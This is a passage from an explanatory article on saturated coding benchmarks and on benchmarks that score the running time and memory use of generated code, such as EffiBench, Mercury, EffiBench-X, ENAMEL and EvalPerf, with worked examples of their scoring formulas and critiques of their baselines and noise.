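When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the new benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, about the same as the best score on SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI dropped it. A new audit then found that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI retracted its recommendation. This time some of the faults made tasks too easy, and engineers judged that the tests for 9.4% of the benchmark would accept incomplete solutions.

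### Matching the response to the cause

A cluster of high scores may mean that models can do the task. Akhtar and colleagues regard this kind of saturation as progress and advise designers to decide in advance when they will retire or revise a benchmark. A retired benchmark can still be used to check quickly that a new model has not lost a basic skill. High HumanEval scores probably do reflect an ability to write short Python functions, at least for a model like Opus 5.5, which also solves most recent contest problems.

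High scores may also come from weak tests that let wrong programs pass. The remedy is to repair the tests. EvalPlus did this for HumanEval, and scores fell because the repaired tests caught wrong programs. Repairs can also raise scores, as removing the overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified would.

If the answers have leaked into the training data, the benchmark needs new tasks. Stricter tests won't help, because a model that has memorized a correct solution will pass those too.

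LiveCodeBench is the best-known attempt to supply new coding problems continually. Jain and colleagues collect problems from contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and record each contest's date. Evaluators then test a model only on problems that appeared after its training data ends. The version in their paper has 612 problems from May 2023 to August 2024, with an average of more than 18 tests each.

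The dates also help to detect contamination. One DeepSeek model, released shortly after August 2023, did much worse on LeetCode problems published after that month. GPT-4o and a Claude 3 model showed similar drops at later dates, close to the end of their training data. Harder contests might explain one of these drops, but probably not several at different times for different models. Each two-month window held only about 40 LeetCode problems, so the size of the drops is uncertain.

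Jain and colleagues also left out the hardest contest problems. Almost no model could solve them, and models are as hard to tell apart when their scores cluster near zero as when they cluster near 100%.

Refreshing a benchmark works only as long as someone keeps adding tasks. *Beyond Passing Tests* points out that LiveCodeBench's latest release, with 1,055 problems, stops at April 2025, so it has no clean problems for models trained on later data. Kadam had to assemble a new set from more recent Codeforces contests to test current models. New tasks don't guarantee that scores will spread out, as LiveBench's index of 0.99 shows, but they do rule out contamination as the reason when scores converge.

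Old tasks can mislead researchers about methods as well as models. When Kadam tried techniques for improving code quality on Gemma 4 31B, seven of them lowered its HumanEval+ score by 7.7 to 11.1 points. On the fresh contests, the same seven changed its score by between -1.5 and +2.9 points, all within the margin of error. The HumanEval+ losses might reflect contamination, or just the fact that a model at 96% has far more room to fall than to rise, and Kadam's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

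### Harder tasks, or a closer look at easy ones

Another response is to make the tasks harder. *Doc2Harness* (2026) has models write the software that runs a coding agent, and it separates models again, with nineteen models scoring from 27% to 53%. It also sorts its test cases into those that no submission passes, those that every submission passes, and those that only some pass. Only the last group affects the ranking, and it includes 51 of the 61 cases on permissions. Any benchmark could publish this count, which would show saturation earlier than the headline score does.

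Writing harder tasks takes time, and checking them takes more, as the two SWE-bench audits show. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) therefore examines whether transcripts, the full records of how models solved tasks, still hold useful information when the tasks are easy. The researchers took tasks that the three best earlier models had all solved and kept only the transcripts in which a newer model also succeeded. A language model then compared these transcripts in pairs with those of earlier models, and the researchers used its judgments to predict how well the newer model would do on harder tasks.

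The prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than with saturated scores alone, which predict no better than guessing the average of the earlier models. On coding tasks, much of the information came from the models' written reasoning. Without it, the error rose from 0.18 to 0.62.

The method is not yet dependable. In mathematics and science, it did no better than guessing the average in four of ten half-year periods, and judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models. Companies that sell closed models also often withhold the reasoning that the method relies on. Still, the study shows that passing solutions can differ in ways that reveal ability, so a saturated score doesn't mean the models are equally good.

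### Why saturation alone does not point to efficiency

If designers decide to measure something else on the same tasks, efficiency is one of several options, as is the cost of running the model. On Vals AI's leaderboard, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.6 points lower than Claude Opus 5 but cost $0.10 per task instead of $1.29. That price difference would matter more to many buyers than the speed of the resulting code.

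There is also a strong case for scoring security. Kadam reports that on SusVibes, a benchmark of changes to real projects, every leading model tested wrote working code 38 to 44 percentage points more often than code that was both working and secure. Kadam also cites a study by Sun and colleagues in which practitioners prioritized code that is easy to read and maintain, while researchers concentrated on security, efficiency and maintainability.

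The best measure to add to a benchmark depends on what the new score is for. Kadam compared the share of fresh contest problems that thirteen current models each solved with several measures of code quality. Models that solved more problems also tended to write more secure code (correlations of 0.95 and 0.97 on two benchmarks) with fewer maintainability problems (−0.96). The share of problems solved correlated only weakly with two efficiency scores (0.22 and 0.15).

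A designer who wants to rank models by ability again should therefore prefer security or maintainability to efficiency. The weak correlations are more promising for a designer who wants information that correctness scores lack, because they may mean that efficiency is a separate quality. But a very noisy measure would also correlate weakly with everything, and with only thirteen models, the observed correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7.

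A benchmark can account for speed within its correctness score. Jain and colleagues, for example, include some large inputs in LiveCodeBench so that programs that use a slow method fail.

Saturation makes efficiency easier to measure in one respect. A fair comparison of running times needs tasks that every model has solved, so Niu and colleagues could use fewer than half of the tasks in HumanEval. With models that pass about 96% of the tasks, the comparison can cover nearly all of them.

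However, timing programs on a saturated benchmark makes sense only after its designers have dealt with leaked answers and weak tests, either of which can inflate scores. If a model has memorised a solution, timing it measures the speed of the remembered program, and Kadam notes that most efficiency benchmarks reuse problems from LeetCode, HumanEval or MBPP. If the tests are weak, an incorrect program that skips a necessary check can pass and run faster than a correct one.

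## EffiBench and Mercury: comparing models with human programmers

A running time of 0.4 seconds is hard to judge without a comparison. Niu and colleagues compared models with one another, which ranks them but doesn't show whether any of them writes fast code. Two benchmarks from 2024, EffiBench and Mercury, compare generated programs with human ones. Both take their problems from LeetCode, where many users have published solutions to the same exercises. EffiBench uses one human solution per problem as the standard, while Mercury uses the range of running times across several.

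### How EffiBench works

*EffiBench* (Huang, Qing and colleagues, 2024) started with 2,605 LeetCode problems that often come up in job interviews and kept those on 11 textbook topics, such as sorting and binary search. Each of the final 1,000 problems has a canonical solution, which is the one with the most stars on LeetCode's discussion forum. GPT-3.5 wrote a test-input generator for each problem, and the standard evaluation runs 100 tests per problem.

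EffiBench describes its canonical solutions as the most efficient on LeetCode, but the team chose them by the number of stars users gave them. Users may also star a solution because it is short or well explained.

EffiBench has a correctness gate, and its main score is normalised execution time, the average ratio of the generated program's running time to the canonical solution's:

$$\text{NET} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{T_i^{\text{model}}}{T_i^{\text{canonical}}}$$

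N is the number of problems the model solved. A value of 1 means that the model's programs take as long as the human ones on average, and higher values mean slower code. The benchmark calculates the same ratio for peak memory and for total memory use, which is the memory a program occupies summed over its running time, in megabyte-seconds. A program that holds 50 megabytes for two seconds uses 100 megabyte-seconds.

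One problem is to count the arrangements of the numbers 1 to n that have exactly k pairs in the wrong order. GPT-3.5's program filled a table with a row for every number up to n and a column for every count up to k. The canonical solution kept only two lists of about k entries and overwrote them as it went. Both programs were correct, but GPT-3.5's had about 70 times the total memory use.

### Is GPT-4's code three times as slow?

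The best-known result from EffiBench is that GPT-4's correct programs took 3.12 times as long to run as the canonical solutions on average. Their peak memory use was 1.92 times as high, and their total memory use was 6.36 times as high. The last figure adds little to the other two, since a program that runs three times as long with twice the memory will have about six times the total memory use. GPT-4 and the other 41 models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are out of date.

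GPT-4's correct programs took, on average, about three times as long as the human solutions. A few extremely slow programs can distort an average of ratios, but they don't explain this one. GPT-4's slowest program took 13.89 times as long as the human solution, but only 1.0% of its correct programs, about five of 508, took more than five times as long. Even if all five had a ratio of 13.89, the average without them would still be about 3.01. On the 210 problems that all seven closed models solved, GPT-4's average ratio was 3.06 and its highest was 4.04. Dividing GPT-4's total running time by the human solutions' total gives 2.88.

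Outliers affect comparisons between models. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 averaged 3.40 times the canonical solution's running time, but one of its programs took 68.71 times as long. Without that program the average would be about 3.27, which would remove nearly half of the model's apparent deficit against GPT-4. On the 210 shared problems the two models were almost level, at 3.07 and 3.06. Measuring efficiency only on correctly solved problems also distorts rankings. StarCoder2-15B had the best ratio of the open models, 2.59, but had solved only about seven problems.

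The ratios are also suspiciously uniform. Nearly every model's average ratio was around 3, whether it solved 1% of the problems or 65%. None of GPT-4's correct programs was faster than the canonical solution. On easy problems, GPT-4's program and the canonical solution should often be almost the same, and chance alone should put some ratios slightly below 1.

A fixed delay that affected only the generated programs, such as loading extra libraries, could explain this. Huang and colleagues also ran an early GPT-3.5's programs with different numbers of tests. The average running time was 0.27 seconds with 10 tests per problem, 0.39 with 100 and 0.56 with 1,000. A hundred times as many tests only about doubled the time, so most of the time with 10 tests must go on something other than solving the problem. If the canonical solutions had the same fixed delay, the ratio with 10 tests should be close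 to 1, but it was 2.36.

Results on HumanEval+ are some evidence against this explanation. The team used the same measuring software there, and 17 open models had average ratios between 0.71 and 1.08, so the software doesn't slow down all generated code. The cause may be how the team prepared the LeetCode programs, or the LeetCode solutions may really be much better than HumanEval's. Huang and colleagues favour a different explanation, that efficient solutions are rare in the models' training data. That could make generated code slower, but it wouldn't obviously slow almost every program by a similar factor.

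The results also depend on the set-up. With older versions of Python on the same processor, GPT-4's ratio fell to about 2.7. The team reports that the ranking of models is fairly stable across environments, but GPT-4 had the lowest ratio of the seven closed models only with Python 3.11, the version used for the main results. With Python 3.8, a version of GPT-3.5 had the lowest ratio, 2.29. Because results vary with the environment, the team offers a public server that tests everyone's programs on the same machine.

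So the figure of 3.12 is a robust average of the team's measurements, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 chose algorithms three times as slow as a good programmer's. Le and colleagues have since re-run the tasks from both EffiBench and Mercury, 30 times each.

### Mercury and the Beyond score

*Mercury* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2024) uses more than one human solution per problem. It contains 1,889 LeetCode tasks, with 256 for testing models, balanced between easy, medium and hard, and the rest for training. Each test task has an average of 18.4 different solutions submitted by LeetCode users. GPT-4 drafted the test generators, and the team checked them by submitting sample tests to LeetCode. The team ran all the human solutions on its own system so that differences between its computers and LeetCode's would not affect the comparison.

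Mercury's score is called Beyond. If the fastest human solution to a task takes time t_min and the slowest t_max, a correct program that takes time r scores

$$p = \frac{t_{\max} - r}{t_{\max} - t_{\min}}$$

A program scores 1 if it is at least as fast as the fastest human solution, and 0 if it is at least as slow as the slowest or fails a test. Beyond is the average of these scores over all tasks and all the programs a model writes for them. It can't exceed the pass rate, and equals it only if every correct program is at least as fast as the fastest human solution.

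Suppose two models each attempt four tasks, and the runtimes of the human solutions to each task range from 100 to 500 milliseconds. Both models solve the first three tasks and fail the fourth, so both have a pass rate of 75%.

| Task | Model A's time | Model A's score | Model B's time | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 ms | 1.0 | 300 ms | 0.5 |
| 2 | 140 ms | 0.9 | 420 ms | 0.2 |
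| 3 | 180 ms | 0.8 | 500 ms | 0 |
| 4 | fails | 0 | fails | 0 |
| **Beyond** | | **67.5%** | | **17.5%** |

These models would have the same Pass@1 score, but their Beyond scores differ by 50 points. The third task also shows a drawback of Beyond, since Model B's program works but scores no higher than one that gives wrong answers.

Du and colleagues tested ten open models from 2023 and 2024. DeepSeek Coder 33B had the highest pass rate, 65.0%, and a Beyond score of 48.5%. The published gap between the two measures is 18.5 points rather than 16.5 because the team calculated it from five programs per task, of which 67.0% passed. Across the ten models, the gap ranged from 9.3 to 18.5 points.

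A small gap doesn't necessarily mean fast code. CodeLlama 7B had the smallest gap, but it solved so few tasks that slow code could lower its score only a little. Dividing Beyond by the pass rate gives the average score of the correct programs, and on this measure CodeLlama 7B (0.75) and DeepSeek Coder 33B (0.72) were about equal. StarCoder2-15B did better, at 0.80. It passed fewer tests than DeepSeek Coder 33B (61.7% against 67.0%) but had a slightly higher Beyond score, 49.2%. Scoring efficiency therefore reversed the order of these two models, though StarCoder2-15B led by less than a point.

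The team then used the training tasks to test whether models could learn to write faster code. Training on pairs of human solutions, with the faster one marked as preferable, raised DeepSeek Coder 33B's Beyond score to 66.5% and cut the gap to 5.8 points. Training it to imitate the fastest solutions lowered the score to 38.3%, partly because the model solved fewer tasks.

Developers still use the benchmark. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026), on a recent coding model, includes Mercury among its evaluations.

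### EffiBench-X: newer problems in six languages

Several members of both teams worked on a successor. *EffiBench-X* (Qing, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 623 problems in Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Ruby and Go. The team took 338 of the problems from LeetCode and the rest from four programming-contest sites, selecting problems released after October 2023 to reduce contamination.

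The baseline for running time was the fastest accepted human solution collected for each problem and language. The memory baseline was chosen separately, so the two can come from different programmers. Where a problem had no human solution in a language, OpenAI's o3-mini translated one from another language, with instructions not to change the algorithm.

The execution-time score inverts EffiBench's ratio. It divides the human baseline's time by the model's time, so a program that takes twice as long as the baseline scores 0.5. The score is capped at 1 for faster programs and is 0 for programs that fail. The model's overall score is the average over all problems.

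Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, reached only about 62% of human efficiency on the paper's headline measure, which combines speed with correctness. It scored zero on the 29.6% of tasks it failed, which accounts for most of the 37.8 points it lost. Its correct programs scored 88% on average. The last column of the table gives this average for several models, calculated by dividing the published score by pass@1.

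| Model | Pass@1 | Execution-time score | Average score of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 47.8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.8% | 61.3% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.4% | 62.2% | 88% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.2% | 47.8% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 24.5% | 56% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 39.3% | 36.6% | 93% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both score 47.8%. Gemini solved many more problems, but its correct programs were much slower relative to the baseline. A user who saw only the score couldn't tell which model solved fewer problems and which wrote slower programs.

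The last column isn't a fair ranking either, because each model solved different problems. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus comes first, perhaps because it solved mainly easy ones. More than half of its answers contained no code that the grading software could extract, each of which counted as zero for efficiency. Comparing models only on problems that all of them solved, as Niu and colleagues did, would remove this source of unfairness.

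The scores of the top two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, are also too close to rank them. DeepSeek-R1's score varied from 61.3% to 63.6% across three runs of the same programs, and Qwen3-32B's 62.2% falls within that range.

The models' programs came closer to the human baseline in scripting languages than in Java, C++ or Go. The table shows the average score of correct programs for two models, calculated as before.

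| Language | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 93% | 88% |
| Python | 90% | 83% |
| JavaScript | 89% | 58% |
| Go | 82% | 39% |
| C++ | 81% | 53% |
| Java | 71% | 41% |

On the full execution-time score, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of the 26 models in Ruby but eleventh in Go, even though it solved more Go problems than any other model. This is some of the better evidence that efficiency scores could change which model a buyer chooses, at least among the models of early 2025. A Python-only benchmark would not have shown this result.

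Qing and colleagues suggest that models have learned better optimisation strategies for widely used scripting languages. Each language also has its own baseline, and the C++ solutions may be more finely tuned than the Ruby ones. Python and Ruby programs also tend to take longer to start, and adding the same startup time to the model's program and the baseline moves the ratio of their running times closer to 1. Of the six languages, Java had the least steady scores, with DeepSeek-R1's varying by more than five points between runs.

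The study also looked at why programs were slow. A poor choice of algorithm was the most common cause for GPT-4o (37.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (29.9%). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, repeated computation (29.5%) and clumsy implementation (29.0%) were slightly more common than a poor choice of algorithm.

### How good a yardstick are human solutions?

Human solutions have advantages as a baseline. They show what speed someone has achieved on a task, so a slower generated program has room for improvement. LeetCode also reports users' running times, which gives them a reason to care about speed that the writers of HumanEval's canonical solutions didn't have. The benchmarks run the human and generated programs on the same machine, so faster hardware speeds up both.

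The three benchmarks compare models with different kinds of human solution. EffiBench uses a popular solution, Mercury uses a range of submissions, and EffiBench-X uses the fastest solution found. The EffiBench-X standard is very demanding, because the fastest of several accepted solutions may contain tricks that few programmers would bother with in ordinary work. Qing and colleagues say they aimed for an "optimized gold standard rather than average human performance". The 62% therefore doesn't mean that a typical programmer would beat the models.

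The cap on the score makes the comparison even harsher. If a model wrote the same program as the expert, random variation would make it look faster on some runs and slower on others. The faster runs would score 100% and the slower ones less, so the average would fall below 100%. Without the cap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's median program ran at 97% of the expert's speed, and about a fifth of its programs were faster than the expert's. Qing and colleagues report that removing the cap did not change the models' ranking.

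Mercury's score depends heavily on who submitted solutions. A program that takes 300 milliseconds scores 0.5 if the human solutions range from 100 to 500. If one more user submits a program that takes 2,100 milliseconds, the first program's score rises to 0.9. The fastest submission affects the score similarly, and the team accepted tasks with as few as two human solutions.

Du and colleagues describe Beyond as a percentile, but the only human times in its formula are the fastest and the slowest. Suppose four human solutions take between 100 and 130 milliseconds and a fifth takes 1,000. A program that takes 200 milliseconds scores 0.89, although it is slower than four of the five. Beyond matches a true percentile only if human running times are spread evenly between the extremes. Du and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this and that real running times are more complicated. They chose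 the simplification because it works with few solutions, and they published their collection software so that others can add more. A true percentile would be less sensitive to a single slow submission, but with 18 solutions it would move in steps of more than five points.

Models may also have trained on LeetCode's public problems and solutions. A memorised solution raises a model's efficiency score if it is fast, but may lower it if the model could have written something faster. Du and colleagues accept that contamination makes Mercury less accurate and have promised to add new tasks. EffiBench-X has a stronger safeguard because it uses only problems released after October 2023, which Qing and colleagues chose because it was a common training cut-off for models such as GPT-4o and o1. Models trained on later data may have seen any of the 623 problems, along with the human solutions that serve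 as the baseline.

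## ENAMEL and EvalPerf: measuring efficiency on HumanEval's own tasks

Unlike EffiBench and Mercury, the 2024 benchmarks ENAMEL and EvalPerf reuse HumanEval's tasks, and EvalPerf adds tasks from MBPP. Both keep the task descriptions but replace the small test inputs and the canonical solutions. This makes it possible to compare the speed of models' code even on tasks that nearly every model solves. ENAMEL's inputs and reference solutions come from a human expert, while EvalPerf's come mostly from language models.

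### ENAMEL's fast references

Qiu and colleagues built ENAMEL from 142 of HumanEval's 164 tasks. They left out tasks whose running time doesn't grow with the input, such as adding two numbers. Every model does well on those, and the running times are so short that they mostly reflect hardware fluctuations.

A human expert then wrote a fast reference solution for each task. The expert first looked for the best algorithm, then tried several ways of writing it and kept the fastest. The table compares three of these reference solutions with the canonical solutions in HumanEval+.

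| Task | Canonical solution | Fast reference |
|---|---|---|
| 10: find the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string | Checks each ending of the string in turn, O(n²) | Uses a string-matching algorithm that passes over the text once, O(n) |
| 36: count the 7s in all numbers below n that are divisible by 11 or 13 | Goes through every number, O(n log n) | Works through the digits of n, O(log n) |
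| 109: decide whether rotating a list can put it in order | Tries every rotation, O(n²) | Counts the places where a number is larger than the next one, O(n) |

If n is one billion in task 36, the canonical solution goes through a billion numbers, while the fast reference takes a few thousand steps for each of n's ten digits. But the fast reference is 43 lines long, compared with five for the canonical solution, and hard to follow. A programmer who only needed answers for small n would be right to prefer the short version.

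Other reference solutions are fast because they use features of Python, not a better algorithm. Task 98 is to count the uppercase vowels at even positions in a string. Most programmers would write a loop, but the expert used the built-in method str.translate. Half of the models Qiu and colleagues tested solved this task, yet the average efficiency score was 0.03, on a scale where the expert's code scores 1.

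Large random inputs don't always expose slow code. Task 31 is to check whether a number is prime. Most large numbers have a small factor, so even a program that tries every smaller divisor usually stops early. Qiu and colleagues tested such a program alongside the Fermat test, a much faster method that wrongly accepts a few numbers that aren't prime. With random inputs, the slow program scored 0.91 and the Fermat test scored 1.25, better than the expert's reference solution. With inputs the expert designed, the slow program scored 0.17, and the Fermat test scored 0 because it failed the correctness check.

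ChatGPT drafted the input generators for every task, and the expert reviewed them, adding unusual cases and worst cases where a task had them. The new inputs also exposed faults in the canonical solutions. Eleven of HumanEval's were wrong and 34 ran over ENAMEL's time limit. The HumanEval+ team had already rewritten the solutions, but 4 of theirs were still wrong and 27 were too slow.

### Levels and time limits

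ENAMEL has four levels of tests with increasingly large inputs, because if all the inputs were very large, most ordinary programs would run out of time and receive the same score. Level 0 has eight small but tricky tests, which a program must pass to count as correct. Levels 1 to 3 have four tests each and measure efficiency. A program that exceeds the time limit at one of these levels still counts as correct, but it scores zero for that level and all higher ones.

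The task of computing the n-th Fibonacci number shows how the levels work. Level 0 goes up to n = 10, which even a program that keeps recomputing the same numbers can handle. Level 1 goes up to 30, which is too much for that program but not for one that builds the sequence step by step. Level 2 goes up to 9,000, and only methods that skip most of the sequence finish in time. Level 3 goes up to 10,000, and only the fastest of those methods finish. Most programmers would write the step-by-step program, which can score only about 0.3.

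The time limit is twice as long as the fast reference takes on its slowest test. When the grader stops a program at the limit, the program's full running time is unknown, and statisticians call such a measurement right-censored. Some earlier evaluations recorded the limit as the running time, which makes a program with an endless loop look as though it had almost finished. ENAMEL's score falls to zero at the limit, so any further running time wouldn't change it.

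For each level, let t be the program's time on the slowest test, t* the fast reference's time on its slowest test, and T the time limit. The program's score f for the level and its overall score e are

$$f = \frac{\max(T - t,\ 0)}{T - t^*}, \qquad e = \frac{3f_1 + 3f_2 + 4f_3}{10}$$

Level 3 has a slightly higher weight than the other two. A program that fails the correctness gate scores 0 overall. To reduce noise, the team runs each test six times and combines the measurements with a method insensitive to outliers.

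Suppose the fast reference takes 0.2, 0.5 and 1 second on levels 1, 2 and 3, so the time limit is 2 seconds. A correct program takes 0.2 seconds on level 1 and 1.4 seconds on level 2, and exceeds the limit on level 3. Its level scores are 1.8/1.8 = 1, 0.6/1.5 = 0.4, and 0. Its overall score is (3 × 1 + 3 × 0.4 + 0)/10 = 0.42.

The score is much stricter on level 3 than on level 1. In this example, a program that took five times as long as the reference on level 1 would still score 0.56 for that level, because its one-second runtime is only half the limit. On level 3, a program that took twice as long as the reference would score 0.

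Absolute scores also depend on the time limit. When Qiu and colleagues raised it from 1.5 to 3.5 times the reference solution's running time, GPT-4 Turbo's average score rose from 0.42 to 0.54. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that a program runs at half the speed of the expert's solution.

### From single programs to eff@k

ENAMEL's headline score, eff@k, extends pass@k to efficiency. It is the expected score of the best of k programs that a model writes for a task, averaged over the tasks. As with pass@k, evaluators draw a larger number n of programs and calculate the average over every possible group of k. If e₍ᵣ₎ is the r-th lowest of the n scores, the estimate for one task is

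$$\text{eff@}k = \sum_{r=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{r-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, e_{(r)}$$

The fraction is the share of groups in which the r-th lowest score is the best one.

Suppose a model writes five programs for a task. Three are wrong and score 0, and two are correct and score 0.42 and 0.90. The estimate of eff@1 is the average of all five scores, 1.32/5 = 0.264. The estimate of eff@2 is the average of the best score in each of the ten possible pairs. The best score is 0.90 in four pairs, 0.42 in three and 0 in the other three, so eff@2 is (4 × 0.90 + 3 × 0.42)/10 = 0.486. The same programs have a pass@1 of 0.4 and a pass@2 of 0.7. If both correct programs had scored 1, eff@k would equal pass@k.

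### ENAMEL's results

Qiu and colleagues tested 30 models, all from 2024 or earlier. The table shows results for the canonical solutions and for some of the models, which each generated one program per task with greedy decoding. The last column is eff@1 divided by pass@1, which is the average score of the correct programs.

| Solutions from | Pass@1 | Eff@1 | Average score of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
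| GPT-4 | 0.831 | 0.454 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.796 | 0.470 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.789 | 0.401 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.746 | 0.421 | 0.56 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 0.746 | 0.408 | 0.55 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.739 | 0.386 | 0.52 |
| ChatGPT | 0.683 | 0.364 | 0.53 |
| Code Llama 34B Python | 0.458 | 0.268 | 0.59 |
| HumanEval (canonical) | 0.908 | 0.455 | 0.50 |
| HumanEval+ (canonical) | 0.972 | 0.513 | 0.53 |

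Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models fell well short of expert-level efficiency. The people who wrote the canonical solutions also fell short. Their correct programs averaged 0.50 and 0.53, about the same as the models'. So on these tasks, the models of 2024 wrote code about as efficient as code by programmers who weren't aiming for speed.

Most of the differences in eff@1 between models come from correctness. In the table, the models' pass@1 ranges from 0.46 to 0.83, while the average score of their correct programs ranges only from 0.51 to 0.59. GPT-4 Turbo overtook GPT-4 on eff@1 by only 0.016, equivalent to full marks on about two tasks, which is too little to rank the two models.

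Saturation should make ENAMEL more informative. If every model solved nearly all the tasks, eff@1 would depend almost entirely on efficiency. But the fast references have been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on them. The team avoided LeetCode problems because models had already trained on their solutions, and ENAMEL now has a similar weakness.

The team also looked separately at 20 "algorithm design" tasks, where the best algorithm is much faster than the obvious one, and 75 "implementation optimisation" tasks, where a better way of writing the code makes it faster. The next table is based on at least 100 randomly sampled programs per task. The team didn't sample GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus this way because of the cost.

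| Model | Algorithm tasks: pass@1 | Eff@1 | Eff@100 | Implementation tasks: pass@1 | Eff@1 | Eff@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.660 | 0.246 | 0.359 | 0.791 | 0.404 | 0.551 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 0.635 | 0.225 | 0.470 | 0.783 | 0.376 | 0.686 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.692 | 0.149 | 0.266 | 0.772 | 0.360 | 0.513 |
| ChatGPT | 0.488 | 0.120 | 0.483 | 0.715 | 0.337 | 0.633 |

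Low scores on the algorithm tasks are unsurprising, since the team chose tasks on which the obvious method is slow. But even 100 attempts often failed to produce a fast program, which is more telling. ChatGPT solved 95% of the algorithm tasks at least once in 100 attempts, but its best programs averaged only 0.48 for efficiency. Extra attempts helped more on the implementation tasks, probably because random variation sometimes produces a faster way of writing the same algorithm.

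Asking models for efficient code made little difference to their scores. When the prompt requested "the most efficient algorithm", Llama 3 70B's eff@1 fell from 0.421 to 0.418 and Mixtral 8x22B's rose from 0.408 to 0.426. On task 36, both models' code still looped through every number below n, even when the prompt named the faster method.

### How EvalPerf finds tasks worth timing

ENAMEL requires an expert to work on every task. *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*, the EvalPerf paper, proposes a largely automatic process called Differential Performance Evaluation.

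To collect correct programs, the team first had 21 open models each write 50 programs for every one of the 563 tasks then in HumanEval+ and MBPP+. It kept the programs that passed EvalPlus's strict tests, which left at least ten correct programs for 342 tasks.

The second step is to create stress inputs. A language model can't reliably write out a list of a million numbers, so the team had DeepSeek Coder 33B write short programs that generate the inputs. For each task, they gave the model a correct solution and two worked examples of the process. The model first reasoned about how the running time grows and which inputs would be slow, then wrote a generator with an adjustable scale. For a function that checks whether a number is prime, the generator finds the largest prime up to the chosen scale, since the function has to try every divisor when the number is prime. The team kept doubling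 the scale until one of the correct programs needed more than 20 seconds or 16 gigabytes of memory.

The third step discards tasks that still don't separate efficient programs from inefficient ones. A task remained only if every correct program executed more than 10,000 instructions, about as many as it takes to print "hello world", and the programs fell into at least four distinct levels of efficiency. The table shows how many tasks remained after each filter, and how many would have remained if the inputs had been the most demanding ones from EvalPlus's correctness tests.

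| Tasks remaining | EvalPlus inputs | New stress inputs |
|---|---|---|
| With at least ten correct programs | 342 | 342 |
| And enough computation | 204 | 271 |
| And at least four levels of cost | 25 | 121 |

The new inputs made nearly five times as many tasks usable, but EvalPerf still kept only about a third of the 342 tasks (the current version has 118). On most of these short programming tasks, the models' correct programs didn't differ enough in efficiency to form four levels, even with very large inputs. The claim that correct programs differ in efficiency therefore holds for a substantial minority of the tasks, and EvalPerf measures models only on that minority.

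The generators may also miss some differences because they concentrate on input size. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency*, give the example of quicksort, a sorting method that is usually fast but can be very slow on a list in reverse order. A random list of the same length would not reveal this weakness. In their method, a language model compares a fast run of a program with a slow one and writes down the condition that seems to cause the slowness. A search program then looks for inputs that meet the condition. They report that, on programming-contest problems, the resulting inputs were 84.5% more demanding than those from EvalPerf's method, which they had to adapt to a different dataset.

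### Scoring a program by its cluster

As the final step before testing new models, EvalPerf groups the correct programs for each task by instruction count. It sorts them from slowest to fastest and starts a new cluster wherever the count drops sharply from one program to the next. The required drop is 20% plus an allowance for short programs, for a total of about 30% for a program that executes a million instructions and just over 20% for one that executes a billion. EvalPerf then keeps the slowest program in each cluster as a reference.

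A new program gets credit for every cluster whose reference it beats. Number the m clusters from 1 for the slowest to m for the fastest. Let tᵢ be the cost of cluster i's reference, and rᵢ the share of all the original programs that are in clusters 1 to i. For a new program with cost t, the Differential Performance Score (DPS) and its normalised form are

$$\text{DPS} = \max\{r_i : t_i > t\}, \qquad \text{DPS}_{\text{norm}} = \max\{i/m : t_i > t\}$$

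Both are 0 if the program beats none of the references. The table shows a made-up task with 100 original programs.

| Cluster | Programs | Share in this and slower clusters | Instructions executed by the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50% | 8 billion |
| 2 | 30 | 80% | 2 billion |
| 3 | 15 | 95% | 500 million |
| 4 | 5 | 100% | 40 million |

A new program that executes 1.2 billion instructions beats the references of clusters 1 and 2. Its DPS is 80%, because 80 of the 100 original programs are in those clusters. Its normalised score is 50%, because it reached the second of four clusters. A program that executes 30 million instructions would score 100% on both measures, as would one that executes 1 million.

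A high DPS may therefore mean only that a program avoids a slow method many other models use. The normalised score is a better measure of how close the program comes to the fastest known cluster. The choice of score affected the ranking in 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo had the highest DPS but the much smaller DeepSeek Coder 6.7B had the highest normalised score.

A model's overall EvalPerf score is its average over the tasks it solved. To rank models fairly, EvalPerf compares two models only on tasks that both solved. *SelfCodeAlign* (2024), a paper on training a coding model, describes the later default rules. Each model writes 100 programs per task, and EvalPerf scores up to 20 of the correct ones if at least ten pass. The leaderboard ranks models by how often they win the pairwise comparisons.

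The DPS compares new code with programs by open models from 2024 or earlier, not with the best possible code. Replacing them with newer models' programs would change every model's score.

### EvalPerf's findings in 2024

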